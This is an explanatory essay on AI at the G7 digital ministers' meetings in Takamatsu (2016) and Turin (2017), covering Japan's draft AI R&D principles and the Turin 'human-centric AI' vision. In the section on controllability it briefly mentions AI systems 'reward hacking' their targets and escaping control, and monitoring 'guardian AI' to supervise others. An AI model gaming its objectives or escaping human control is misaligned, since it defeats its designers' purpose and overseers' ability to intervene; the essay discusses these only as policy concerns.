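# AI at the G7 digital ministers' meetings, from Takamatsu (2016) to Turin (2017)

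## How AI reached the G7 at Takamatsu in April 2016

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum in which Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, joined by the European Union, discuss shared economic and political problems. Its ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) at two successive meetings, in Takamatsu, Japan, in April 2016 and in Turin, Italy, in September 2017. At Takamatsu, Japan asked the other members to start work on shared principles for AI research and development. At Turin, the ministers adopted a "vision of human-centric A.I.", which the heads of government cited at their summit in Charlevoix, Canada, in June 2018. Japanese officials have since described the Takamatsu meeting in stronger terms than the ministers used in 2016, so it is useful to distinguish what Japan proposed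 there from what the meeting adopted.

### The G7 and its ministerial tracks

The G7 dates from 1975, when six governments met at Rambouillet in France after the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and Russia in 1998, but the others excluded Russia in 2014 after it invaded Crimea. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, in *France's action in the G7* (2025), says the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. Instead, one member holds the presidency for a year, during which it hosts the summit, convenes the ministers, provides the resources for the work and chooses the priorities. A subject therefore tends to reach the G7 because the host wants it there, and the next host is free to drop it. Japan held the presidency in 2016, Italy in 2017 and Canada in 2018.

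G7 ministers responsible for the same field also meet separately from the leaders. The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* calls these strands of work ministerial tracks and lists seven for that year, including one for the digital sector. Each track does technical work that can inform the leaders' summit.

Neither level makes law. The G7 has no treaty or constitution, as The Canadian Encyclopedia notes, and *The Group of Seven*, from the German Federal Ministry of Health, attributes the force of its decisions to the members' combined political and economic weight. Such texts are usually called soft law, meaning written norms that carry an expectation of compliance but no legal duty. The value of a G7 declaration lies in its exact wording and in which governments endorse it, and both are on record for Takamatsu.

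### A lapsed meeting and a new subject

By 2016 the G7's ICT ministers had not met for about two decades. The hosts said 21 years, and *Open forum* (Digital Watch, 2016), a report on a session that Japan held later that year, dates the previous meeting to 1995. *G7 ICT Ministers Make Advances in Kagawa* (Dragus, 2016), written for the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, dates it to 1996, when ministers agreed to implement a World Trade Organization agreement on information technology. In the meantime, the leaders had issued a charter on the "global information society" at Okinawa in 2000 and returned to digital matters at Deauville in 2011. Japan used its presidency to revive the separate meeting for the ministers in charge.

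Some weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times reported that Japan's government would bring basic rules for AI research to Takamatsu, citing the recent victory of Google's program AlphaGo over a grandmaster of the board game Go. An expert panel at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which was to host the meeting, had estimated that AI would be worth 121 trillion yen (about 1.1 trillion dollars at the time) to the Japanese economy by about 2045. Some experts expected AI to overtake the human brain in the same year, according to Nation Thailand's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a report from Tokyo dated 16 April. The report also mentioned growing public worry about programs that might run out of control or leak personal information.

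The two newspapers gave different impressions of how hard Japan meant to push. Nation Thailand reported that the Japanese government wanted international rules with which AI developers "will have to comply", including a requirement that people be able to stop a program in an emergency. But it also reported that Tokyo expected the ministers to confirm only that as many countries as possible should keep discussing the matter. The Japan Times wrote of eight principles and of deeper discussions that would involve bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental organisation that later supported the G7's work on AI. It also expected the ministers to discuss copyright in music and novels made with AI, but the documents they adopted do not mention the subject.

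### What Japan put on the table

Japan handed out a one-page paper, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It lists eight "proposed principles", from transparency to accountability, for AI "to be networked", meaning AI systems connected to the internet or other networks and so to each other. The ministry introduced the list by writing that it was "necessary to begin discussions" toward an international guideline that developers would take into account in their work. The paper does not contain the compulsory rules described in the mid-April press report, and those rules may only have been the journalist's interpretation. MIC's *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* labels the paper "distributed material", meaning that one government gave it out and the meeting did not adopt it.

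Sanae Takaichi, then minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired the talks. According to Kagawa Prefecture's summary of the results, *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合の開催結果*, the ministers began at 3 p.m. on Friday 29 April, resumed at 10:15 a.m. on Saturday and met the press at 12:30 p.m. That left less than seven hours for four sessions, on topics ranging from economic growth and cybersecurity to the United Nations' development goals. The first session covered both AI and the "internet of things", the connection of everyday objects to networks.

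Few of the participants were ministers in the ordinary sense. MIC's *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) lists state secretaries for Germany and Italy, an under secretary for the United States, a director general for France and an assistant deputy minister for Canada. Officials of that rank do not usually commit their governments to new international principles on the basis of a one-page handout, and there is no sign that Takaichi asked them to. The Japan Times reported that, after the first day, she said she had presented the eight principles and found general support for her call for further discussion. This is the earliest account of her colleagues' response, and the support it describes was only for further discussion.

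Industry, academics and officials held a parallel conference in Takamatsu on the Friday, before the ministers convened. MIC's *G7 ICT Multi-stakeholders’ Conference in Takamatsu, Kagawa Executive Summary of The Discussion* (2016) lists AI among the emerging technologies discussed there, alongside big data and robotics. The participants wanted safety and reliability "without hindering innovation". The summary mentions neither a guideline for AI developers nor a set of principles.

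### What the ministers adopted

The meeting adopted three documents, totalling 16 pages by Dragus's count. The first, the G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* (2016), sets out longer-term aims and principles, and AI does not appear in it. The closest item is a promise to "facilitate R&D and adoption of emerging technologies", the last of six listed under innovation.

The second is the Joint Declaration, an action plan of 34 paragraphs in which the G7 ministers (2016) mentioned AI once. In paragraph 27 they reaffirmed their commitment to encouraging research on emerging technologies and named five examples: the internet of things, big data analytics, 5G mobile networks, AI and robotics. In softer terms, they said that they "plan to ensure" that their policies take account of the wider social and economic implications of such technologies, "while remaining technology neutral". The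 last phrase is awkward for Japan's project. Technology neutrality ordinarily means that governments do not write rules for one technology, and a guideline for AI developers is hard to describe as anything else, though a voluntary one may escape the objection.

The ministers used much firmer language where they had a common position. In the same declaration, they "oppose" unjustified requirements to store data inside a country and set a figure and a date for bringing new users online, but they use no comparably firm language about AI.

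Japan's idea got furthest in the third document, an annex entitled "G7 Opportunities for Collaboration". It is a catalogue of some three dozen entries, most of which begin with the name of a government and the words "welcomes collaboration". The United States offered a scheme to extend internet access and Britain a 5G research centre in Surrey. One entry in the G7 annex is about AI:

- Japan, Germany and Italy welcome joint study of ICT services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics.
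- The study is to "discuss and share information on possible principles" for developing networked AI, and on its social and economic impacts.

Germany, Italy and Japan put their names to this entry, in which they welcomed a study of "possible" principles. The entry does not give the number of principles or refer to the list that Japan had handed out. Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the European Union did not join the three countries. The EU's own related contribution was the Human Brain Project, a research programme whose aims include "brain-like technologies".

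All the G7 members expressed goodwill toward the entry, not only the three governments involved. In paragraph 32 of the declaration, they undertook to promote the opportunities in the annex, both within the G7 and in international organisations, and welcomed efforts to assess the social and economic impact of ICT. In the annex's opening sentence, the members "seek to share information" on the entries and encourage one another to consider joining in. They extended the same goodwill to the study of AI principles as to the digitisation of museum collections and Canadian student exchanges.

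### The press conference

The delegations met reporters together as soon as the talks ended, and MIC's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), is the best evidence of what they thought of Japan's proposal. Takaichi spoke first. After going through the three documents, she gave what she called her impressions as chair, saying that the G7 should lead the way, with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, in assessing AI's effects and in developing "AI development principles". This went well beyond paragraph 27, but she offered it as her own view of what should happen. A few minutes later she said that the G7's common views were "duly reflected in the outcome documents", which implies that the principles were not yet a common view.

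Each visiting delegation then summed up. Five of the seven speakers mentioned the goal of getting another 1.5 billion people online by 2020. None of the seven mentioned AI, though the governments of two of them, Germany's Matthias Machnig and Italy's Antonello Giacomelli, had joined Japan in the annex entry. Andrus Ansip of the European Commission said he agreed with everything Takaichi and the British minister had said, which taken literally includes Takaichi's call for principles. But the remark reads more like courtesy than policy, since he went straight on to the two subjects he wanted to stress, the free flow of data and access to the internet.

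Britain's Ed Vaizey spoke about AI only because a reporter from the Kyodo news agency asked him about international rules for developing it. He called Japan's approach "very sensible", said that the meeting had helped to push AI up his own government's agenda, and wanted to work with Japan on "refining these principles". This is the clearest support for the principles that any foreign delegate gave in public at Takamatsu. But it was a reply to a journalist that committed only Britain, and "refining" implies that the principles were not yet agreed. Britain had also not put its name to the annex entry.

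Takaichi returned to the subject when the broadcaster NHK asked what Japan would do next. This time she said that Japan, Germany and the OECD were leading the assessment of AI's impact, and that "we are also developing or discussing" guidelines. The annex lists Italy as the third partner, and the OECD attended only as an observer. The event ran with simultaneous interpretation in five languages, so the mistake may not be hers, and the English wording of her answer is not strong evidence of what she said. The official English record leaves unclear whether guidelines were being developed or only discussed.

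### Did the other countries agree?

Yukiko Tsuchiya, a MIC official, wrote in the slides *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018) that Takaichi had made a proposal at Takamatsu and that "the participating countries agreed to her proposal". Someone who knows that Japan brought eight principles to the meeting will easily conclude that the G7 endorsed them in 2016.

Tsuchiya's wording was slightly different. On her slide, the proposal is that the G7 countries should take the lead in international discussions, with a view to guidelines that would be "non-regulatory and non-binding". The list of eight appears in a footnote, as a "tentative proposal" that Japan distributed beforehand. On this reading, the countries agreed to lead discussions. That is plausible, because it fits what Takaichi said after the first day and Vaizey's answer, no delegation is on record as objecting, and governments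 often agree orally to things they do not write down.

The written record, part of which comes from Tsuchiya's own ministry, still supports a weaker claim than the slide. MIC's summary of outcomes, published the day the meeting closed, uses "we agreed" for the results on the internet of things, data localisation, cyber attacks and internet access. For AI, it uses "Japan proposed", referring to a study of the impacts of networked AI that would be linked with discussion of possible principles. The ministry's shorter English notice, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology in Takamatsu* (2016), makes the same distinction. The only other item that either text describes as a proposal is a Japanese plan for high-quality infrastructure. The ministry's officials had good reason to report a success for their minister, yet on the day they did not claim agreement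 on AI. That seems to me the strongest single piece of evidence against the later version.

Outside observers saw no breakthrough on AI either. The day after the meeting, Dragus counted 35 commitments in the declaration and discussed their subjects at some length without mentioning AI.

The G7 ministers next met in Turin in 2017. In an annex to their declaration, they wrote of "the debate initiated by" the Takamatsu meeting and named Japan's draft guidelines as one example of the exchanges that had followed. The texts from 2016 support no stronger claim. The members were content for talks on AI principles to go ahead, and three of them offered to take part in a study, but the principles remained Japan's.

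Takaichi herself, prime minister since October 2025, has given the most generous account. Takaichi (2026), in *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ*, addressed governments that support the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on generative AI that Japan launched in 2023. She told them that at the 2016 meeting she had called for international discussion of AI's impact and of development principles, and had "compiled" the AI development principles. Her statement is accurate if the Japanese verb, *torimatomeru*, means drawing up a list, which her ministry did. The verb can also mean bringing several parties to a settlement, and nothing the ministers adopted at Takamatsu supports the statement in that sense.

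The talks continued after Takamatsu. The ministers left the follow-up to the discretion of each presidency and welcomed Italy's intention to call a meeting in 2017, and Japan offered to host a review seminar before then. In 2016, without waiting for a mandate from the other six members, MIC set up an expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society. Its tasks included contributing to the international discussions on guidelines, and by July 2017 it had a full draft ready for other governments to read.

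## Japan's principles for AI developers

The eight principles that Japan handed out at Takamatsu came from a panel of 37 experts. MIC had convened the panel in February 2016 under Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, to study the effects of AI, looking ahead to the 2040s. The panel published the principles in an interim report on 15 April, two weeks before the meeting, according to MIC's *検討の背景及び今後の検討事項* (2016), a briefing that officials prepared that autumn. Over the next fifteen months, a successor body turned the list into draft guidelines with nine principles and weakened several of the original eight.

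### Networked AI

The formal definition of networked AI in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *報告書2017（案）* (2017) covers any system with at least one AI component connected to a communications network. This would include both a translation service that runs on a remote server and a factory robot that takes its instructions from one.

The experts concentrated on connection mainly because it extends a program's reach. A program built for one narrow task gains new uses once people combine it with other programs, and its faults can then spread through the network and across borders. MIC's secretariat to the council made this argument in a December 2016 issues paper and used it to justify an international text, reasoning that other countries have little need to share guidance about an AI system that cannot connect to anything.

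Connecting AI systems can also produce faults that no single developer would see. The 2016 panel listed ten kinds of risk. One was that very different AI systems on the same network would interact and cause events that nobody intended, or that a network fault would make the AI itself malfunction. Another was an attack so discreet that its victims never noticed. But connection explains only part of the panel's concern, because the list also includes opaque algorithms, loss of control and the invisible manipulation of people's decisions, all of which could arise with a stand-alone machine. MIC is also the telecommunications ministry, which may have encouraged the emphasis on networks.

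The secretariat accordingly proposed that the guidelines exclude AI that cannot technically connect to any network, as well as research in a closed laboratory with no outside connection, partly out of respect for academic freedom. The first exemption would have covered very little AI, since the panel had already observed that most AI then working offline could technically go online.

### The eight principles of 2016

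MIC's one-page paper for Takamatsu lists eight principles, with a line or two on each: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. User assistance means that the system should help people and offer them choices. Privacy covers third parties as well as users, and ethics means respecting human dignity and individual autonomy during research and development.

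Security and safety are easier to confuse. Security concerns threats to the system, while safety concerns the danger the system poses to people's lives or bodies. The Takamatsu paper equates security with robustness and dependability. The secretariat later explained that this means the system should keep its information confidential, intact and available, work as its designers and users intended, resist control by unauthorised people, and withstand physical attacks and accidents. A robot that crushes someone's foot because of a poor sensor is unsafe even if nobody has attacked it, while a thief who copies a chatbot's records breaches its security without injuring anyone. The two principles overlap when an intruder takes control of a moving machine that could injure someone.

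The secretariat's main division in the list was between accountability, the only principle about the developer's own responsibility, and the other principles, which concern the AI's functions. Transparency, for example, means that people should be able to verify and explain a system's behaviour, whereas accountability is a duty that developers owe to users and other stakeholders. A developer could build a fully transparent system and still refuse to answer questions about it.

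The experts did not always define these terms as the ministry did. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who became technical adviser to the drafting group, wrote in *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be?* (2016) that accountability meant an AI system's ability to explain what it says and does. The ministry's list puts that ability under transparency.

### From eight principles to nine

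The successor body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, first met on 31 October 2016, with Sudoh again as chair. Its members included the heads of NTT Data, Hitachi and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, a policy director from Google, professors of law, economics and computer science, and Noriko Kondo of a study group on technology for older people. A subgroup under Susumu Hirano of Chuo University worked on the principles, and another assessed the likely effects of networked AI.

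In its December paper, the secretariat suggested a ninth principle, "collaboration", under which developers would pay attention to interconnection and interoperability, the ability of systems to link up and work together. The secretariat wanted to include the benefits of networking in a list that was mostly about risks. Hitoshi Mitomo, the council's deputy chair, had warned that stressing risks too much would leave a negative impression.

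The secretariat also wanted to put collaboration first, partly because people who cite a long list tend to name the first two or three items, and with this order they would mention a benefit alongside a risk. The secretariat conceded one drawback, that interoperability is not a problem unique to AI, but the council accepted the new order.

MIC took public comments until 31 January 2017 and held an international forum at the University of Tokyo on 13 and 14 March. The ministry's advance programme lists Edward Felten, a former White House technology official, and speakers from Google, the European Parliament's secretariat and the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies. According to the council, participants favoured open and continuing global debate, a human-centred society and soft law.

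The forum endorsed MIC's earlier choice of a non-binding framework. The Takamatsu paper had cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as models, and the December paper had described the future text as non-binding. The secretariat also thought it was too early to consider legal rules on how AI systems connect with one another while the technology was in its infancy.

The council had a draft report by June, and MIC announced the final report on 28 July in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The report contained the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions", with nine principles. The table compares them with the Takamatsu list, using the English wording in Tsuchiya's slides for the nine principles.

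| Principle, in the 2017 order | Takamatsu paper, April 2016 | Draft guidelines, mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Absent | Pay attention to interconnectivity and interoperability |
| Transparency | Ensure the ability to explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to the verifiability of inputs and outputs and the explainability of judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure controllability by humans | Pay attention to controllability |
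| Safety | Take care not to endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | Take care not to harm life, body or property "through actuators or other devices" |
| Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Take care not to infringe the privacy of users and third parties | Same in substance |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Same in substance |
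| User assistance | Take care to assist users and give them choices | Same in substance |
| Accountability | Accomplish accountability to stakeholders | Make efforts to fulfil accountability to stakeholders |

Four of the original eight principles became weaker. Developers now had only to pay attention to transparency, controllability and security, rather than ensure them, and to make efforts towards accountability. The words "by humans" disappeared from the controllability principle. The safety principle became broader by covering property, but narrower by referring to harm done through actuators, the parts of a machine that turn signals into movement. That wording seems to exclude injuries caused by bad medical advice on a screen.

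One reason for the softer verbs was doubt about technical feasibility. Kazushi Kuse, IBM Japan's chief technology officer, told the drafting group that transparency and control were hard to guarantee, but that developers had to do something.

### What the draft asks about control and transparency

Under the principle of controllability, the council expected developers to try to verify and validate a system in advance. The secretariat used "verification" to mean checking formal consistency and "validation" to mean checking that the system is suitable in substance. The council also expected developers to pay attention to whether people, or other trustworthy AI, can supervise the system effectively and intervene when something goes wrong, as far as the characteristics of the technology allow.

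According to the December paper, developers would check in advance for "reward hacking", in which an AI system meets its formal target in a way that defeats its designer's purpose. If a system seemed likely to escape control, or if the likelihood was unclear, they would first test it in a closed space without an outside connection. Intervention meant stopping the system, disconnecting it or repairing it. Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer in the drafting group, pointed out that an emergency stop can itself cause an accident, and asked for attention to how control would pass to a human.

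The reference to other trustworthy AI matches an idea in Hori's essay. He doubted that people could directly control all the AI embedded in society, and proposed "guardian AI" to watch other systems and steer them away from undesirable results. He admitted that researchers had not studied such systems much. The council's list of future tasks includes research on technology that can monitor, warn, stop or disconnect other AI, so the draft relied in part on tools that still had to be developed. The council's overview gives no test for deciding which AI is trustworthy enough to supervise another.

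The demands for transparency shrank more visibly. In its final report of June 2016, the panel wanted developers to open up the mechanisms of inference and avoid black-box algorithms. Maruyama, a council member, then argued that a strict requirement would hold back development because the workings of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, are so hard to inspect. He asked for "reasonable transparency" rather than complete transparency, and the council largely adopted his position. The 2017 commentary asks for verifiable inputs and outputs and explainable judgments within a reasonable range, depending on the technology and its use. It adds that the principle is not meant to require developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and that they should interpret it with regard for privacy and trade secrets.

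This is a smaller loss than it may seem, because published code does not necessarily explain a decision. Hori imagined an internet-connected toilet that compares its user with a huge number of other people and tells him he will die within a month. Even if all the toilet's source code were open, he still would not know why he would die or what to do about it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company develops the driving software for 300 driverless delivery vans, which exchange road data with one another and with a city's traffic lights. The demands below come from applying the council's commentary to this invented example.

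- Collaboration: use standard data formats and open interfaces, so that vans of other makes can share warnings, and license essential patents fairly.
- Transparency: keep records that let an investigator compare what a van's sensors reported with what the van did, and obtain an explanation of its decision.
- Controllability: test before launch that an operator, or a supervising program, can take over or halt a van.
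- Safety: reduce hazards in the design, for instance by capping speed near pedestrians, and explain how the software chooses when it cannot avoid every collision.
- Security: build the vans from the outset so that an intruder who breaks into one cannot steer the rest.
- Privacy: assess in advance what the cameras will collect about passers-by, and limit it by design.
- Ethics: check that biased training data has not made the software worse at recognising some groups of people.
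- User assistance: give dispatchers timely warnings, real choices and controls that are easy to operate.
- Accountability: tell the delivery firm and local residents what the vans can and cannot do, and act on what they say in return.

Transparency and privacy can conflict. After a van hits a cyclist, investigators can check what its cameras recorded only if the company has kept the footage, which also shows the faces, number plates and front doors of everyone the van has passed. The council foresaw such conflicts but did not rank its principles. The secretariat had considered an order of priority, but suggested that a general commitment to balancing the values at stake might make one unnecessary. Harumichi Yuasa, a member of the drafting group, asked who would pay to store the logs and where they would be kept. The van company could decide to delete footage after a week unless there had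 been a crash, but the principles give no guidance on whether a week is too long or too short.

### One list for every kind of AI

In his slides for the council's first meeting, Hori asked who should follow the guidelines, when, how and for which systems. He called for fine-grained guidelines that vary with purpose, technique and context of use. In his essay, he wrote that a system that gives health advice needs to explain its output, but a program that plays Go does not. A collision-avoidance system has no time to give explanations in an emergency, he wrote, so they have to come at the design stage and after an accident.

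Preferred Networks (2018), a Japanese AI company, submitted *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* to a different government council, which was discussing principles for a human-centred AI society. The company criticised the definition of AI and distinguished three things that people call AI: hypothetical general-purpose AI, information systems of any kind, and applications of statistical machine learning. It cited MIC's draft as an example of the second usage. The draft defines AI software as software that changes its own outputs or programs in use, for example by learning from data. The company pointed out that a Japanese typing program does this when it reorders its suggestions to suit the user, and so do ordinary shopping sites. It recommended that anyone using such a broad definition drop the word "AI" and write principles for information systems in general.

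The drafters kept the common list general and let others adapt it. The secretariat proposed one set of guidelines for all fields, with separate guidelines for particular fields if the people working in them wanted any, and four members of the drafting group supported this structure. The draft's basic philosophies also include technological neutrality. On transparency, the December paper likewise avoided specifications for any one AI technique, because techniques were changing fast and developers were combining them. Most of the duties in the commentary apply only as far as the chosen technology allows.

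These replies answer Hori's objection better than they answer the company's. A flexible duty can suit both a Go program and a car, though the developer must still judge how much is enough to meet it. It does not help anyone decide which software the guidelines cover.

### The fear of a chilling effect

The sharpest dispute came at a joint subgroup meeting on 20 July 2017, eight days before publication. According to the minutes, a Mr Yamamoto, who represented IBM Japan in Kuse's absence, objected to the draft's statement that its definition of AI "may include" general-purpose AI, meaning systems not confined to a particular task. He said that such systems had no prospect of practical use yet and that nobody knew what risks they would bring. He argued that even voluntary guidelines could in effect restrict or discourage researchers who tried to comply, and that it was unclear how other countries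 would treat the text.

Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, answered that if general-purpose AI was so remote, including it could not hinder anyone's present work. He added that its behaviour would be harder to predict than that of specialised AI, which was a reason not to exempt it, and that the council could always remove it later. Hori, who had asked in October whether guidelines made sense at all when large American companies were already so far ahead, now sided with Ohya and defended the draft as a way to let researchers work with confidence. Google's representative suggested leaving general-purpose AI to a section on future work. Kondo said that the principles were common sense and that developers who could not support them would make users uneasy.

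The best argument that guidelines might help developers had come up seven weeks earlier, at the council's June meeting. According to the minutes, Ohya reported a view from the drafting group that AI research would increasingly need approval from ethics reviewers, as medical research already did. On this view, reviewers without a standard tend to refuse when in doubt, so researchers who could cite internationally shared guidelines would get approval more easily. This is plausible, but neither side named a project that guidelines had helped or stopped.

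The draft addressed such fears in general by being non-binding, promising to avoid an "excessive burden on developers", and remaining open to constant revision. Yamamoto remained unconvinced and turned down a compromise wording at the same meeting. He had some reason to suspect that soft law might become more binding. In December the secretariat had floated the ideas of tying public procurement and research grants to the principles and having an independent body certify AI, with lighter legal liability for people who used certified AI. The council's June 2017 overview mentions none of these measures and gives governments the milder tasks of encouraging dialogue and supporting developers.

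### From the draft to the AI Guidelines for Business

Several members thought developers felt singled out because there was no matching text for those who use AI. MIC responded with draft principles on AI utilisation in July 2018 and full guidelines in August 2019, according to a later ministry chronology. The text for developers, which the G7 ministers mentioned at Turin, remained a draft.

The AI Guidelines for Business have since replaced it. MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) first published them in April 2024 as a "living document", according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026). The 2017 council still approves important changes to them, and Sudoh was still its chair in March 2026, according to MIC's report on that year's work.

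Japan has also mostly kept to soft law. Only one of the 28 articles in its 2025 AI Act places a real duty on companies, and none carries a penalty (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026). Preferred Networks, which had criticised the 2017 definition, told the government in a 2024 presentation that soft law centred on the business guidelines was the right framework and that legislating so soon after the guidelines were published would be hasty.

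The ministries issued version 1.1 in March 2025. In *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), they reported that their expert advisers had asked for the next update to spell out the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of "physical AI", which acts in the material world. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026 (Kitahama Partners, *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)*, 2026) and was still current in August.

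## Human-centric AI in the Turin declaration of 2017

The G7 ministers met again in Turin on 25 and 26 September 2017, eight weeks after Japan's draft guidelines. Italy now held the presidency and was mainly interested in industrial production. It invited the industry ministers as well as the ICT ministers and titled the meeting "Making the Next Production Revolution Inclusive, Open and Secure". The ministers adopted a vision of "human-centric" AI in one paragraph of their declaration and a short annex, but did not explain what would make an AI system human-centric.

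### Italy's theme and the Taormina mandate

"Next Production Revolution" is the OECD's name for the change in manufacturing that comes from combining digital technologies with new materials and processes. The Italian Ministry of Economic Development, which hosted the meeting, listed the industrial use of AI as one cause of this change, along with robotics, 3D printing and real-time data analysis. The ministry expected the change to modernise production, but warned that employment could suffer if governments did not plan for it.

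At their May summit in Taormina, Sicily, the G7 leaders (2017) had listed nine policy priorities in the *G7 People-Centered Action Plan on Innovation, Skills and Labor* and told their ministers to work out the details. AI comes under the second priority, together with access to the digital world, the free flow of information and data protection. The leaders wanted to "advance towards the development and use of Artificial Intelligence" because they saw it as a driver of inclusive growth. They did not ask for principles or name any risk specific to AI, although they acknowledged in their summit communiqué (G7, 2017) that automation was changing the future of work.

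Two consultations took place in Turin on 25 September. One was a conference for companies, researchers and civil society, with sessions on small firms, data and the benefits of AI, according to Digital Watch's *G7 Innovation Week*. The other was the first meeting of the I-7, the Strategic Advisory Board to G7 Leaders on People-Centered Innovation, which the leaders had set up at Taormina. The meeting brought together 38 experts, according to Monika Ermert's *G7 ICT Ministers* (2017), a report for the news service Intellectual Property Watch.

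The I-7 devoted one of its three sessions to AI. According to Team Digitale's *Innovators' Key Points to G7 leaders* (2017), an Italian government account, the question was how AI could help governments make better decisions and deliver services. The board's chair, Diego Piacentini, Italy's commissioner for the digital agenda, reported that governments should become "model users" of digital innovation. This treated governments as customers for AI, whereas Japan's experts had mostly discussed the duties of its developers. In their declaration, the ministers "take note" of his summary, a phrase that acknowledges a document without endorsing it.

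### One paragraph and an annex

The G7 ministers' declaration (2017) has 58 numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 22 lists AI among several technologies that create opportunities for small firms, and paragraph 44, at the end of the part on openness, is entirely about AI. By comparison, intellectual property has five paragraphs.

In paragraph 44, the ministers recognise that AI could bring "immense benefits" and endorse, for the digital economy, a vision of "human-centric A.I. which drives innovation and growth". They give all stakeholders a role in an exchange of perspectives, which should focus on growth and social well-being while promoting the development of AI. They "further develop this vision" in Annex 2.

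The second sentence is ambiguous. The ministers may have meant only human-centric AI that produces growth, or they may have assumed that all of it does. Either way, growth is an effect of such AI and does not explain what makes it human-centric.

The annex, titled "G7 Multistakeholder Exchange on Human Centric AI for Our Societies", is about 400 words long. It opens with a list of benefits, from faster decisions to better lives for disabled people. The third paragraph comes closest to a definition, where the ministers describe a human-centric approach as one "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values". This is a different and more demanding goal than growth, since profitable software can break the law. But governments write the laws and policies, so any of them could remove a conflict by changing the law instead of the software.

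The ministers then "acknowledge the importance of" four things:

- understanding that policy-makers, industry and civil society have thoroughly researched and understood the economic, ethical, cultural, regulatory and legal issues linked to AI;
- noting the discussions among stakeholders about nine subjects, from economic growth to safety;
- exploring multistakeholder approaches to policy and regulatory issues;
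- having a better understanding of how society can realise AI's potential "fully and equitably", and of how workers will acquire the skills to use it.

A government could do all four by sending officials to conferences and reading the reports they bring back. The four mention developers only as part of "industry", and none requires anyone to build, test, explain or withdraw a system.

The first item is also oddly worded. Its literal meaning is that it is important to know that other people have understood the issues. "Ensuring that" they had understood them would make more sense, and would also have been a commitment. The wording is probably not a typing error, because the Japanese government's provisional translation reproduces it. That translation appears in *国際的な議論等諸外国の動向* (2018), a briefing by the secretariat of Japan's council on human-centred AI principles.

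The ministers were more willing to act on other subjects. In Annex 1, on small firms, they "intend to" promote several measures and "will" work to reduce administrative barriers for start-ups. In Annex 3, on cybersecurity, they intend to run awareness campaigns. These are not legal obligations either, but someone could check a year later whether the campaigns had taken place. The only comparable promise in the AI annex is that the ministers, with support from the OECD, "will play our role" in making sure that dialogue raises awareness of the need for a human-centric approach.

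### A loan that the software refuses

A hypothetical bank receives 1,000 loan applications a year from small firms. Its staff used to approve 600, of which 30 defaulted. The bank now uses scoring software that approves 700, of which 28 default. A hundred more firms can buy equipment and hire people, and the bank has fewer bad loans. But when a baker asks why her application was rejected, the bank cannot tell her, because nobody knows how the software weighed her records.

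The software passes the growth test in paragraph 44. If national law does not entitle applicants to reasons, the software is also in harmony with the law. It fits the ministers' policies well, since in Annex 1 they support more varied sources of finance for small firms. To argue that it conflicts with "our values", the baker could point to paragraph 12 of the declaration, where the ministers list transparency, trust and consumer protection among the foundations of a successful digital economy. The bank could reply that lending to a hundred more firms is what the ministers meant by inclusiveness. The declaration and its annexes do not rank these values, so they do not settle whether the software is human-centric.

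The answer could also vary by country. If another G7 member gave applicants a legal right to reasons, the same software would be in harmony with one member's laws but not the other's, even though both governments had endorsed the same vision.

Japan's principles are more useful to the baker. The software fails under the Takamatsu wording, which called for "ensuring" that people could explain a system's behaviour. The softer draft of July 2017 says the developer must pay attention to explainability within a reasonable range, so a developer who had tried and found no workable method might still comply. The Conference toward AI Network Society nevertheless listed bank lending among the uses of AI to be assessed, and warned that black-box decisions could leave an organisation unable to give customers an explanation or satisfy a regulator's inspection. Its commentary also asks developers to take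 measures against unfair discrimination that stems from prejudice in the training data. The Japanese draft was not binding and would give the baker no right to an answer, but she could learn from it what to ask for and whom to ask, which she could not learn from the Turin texts.

### Turin beside the eight principles

Most of the Takamatsu list reappears in Annex 2 in a reduced form. The ministers considered it important to note the discussion of nine subjects, including transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. Security appears as "cybersecurity". Ethics appears only as "ethical" issues for research, without the respect for human dignity and individual autonomy that Japan had proposed, and user assistance is not included.

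The declaration omits human control, which is surprising in a text about human-centric AI. Neither paragraph 44 nor the annex mentions supervising a system, overriding it or switching it off. At most, a reader might infer these from the term "human-centric".

Economic growth, job creation, productivity and innovation come first among the nine subjects, before any of the subjects on Japan's list. MIC's secretariat expected anyone citing a long list to name only the first few items. People who do that with this list will mention growth, jobs and productivity.

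The declaration mentions Japan's guidelines once, in brackets, as an example of "national and international events". The ministers described them as "organized by" MIC's advisory experts, a phrase that suggests a conference rather than a set of draft principles. The Japanese translation corrects this by calling them a draft that the experts had compiled. Neither version gives the guidelines' content or the number of principles, and the ministers do not endorse them.

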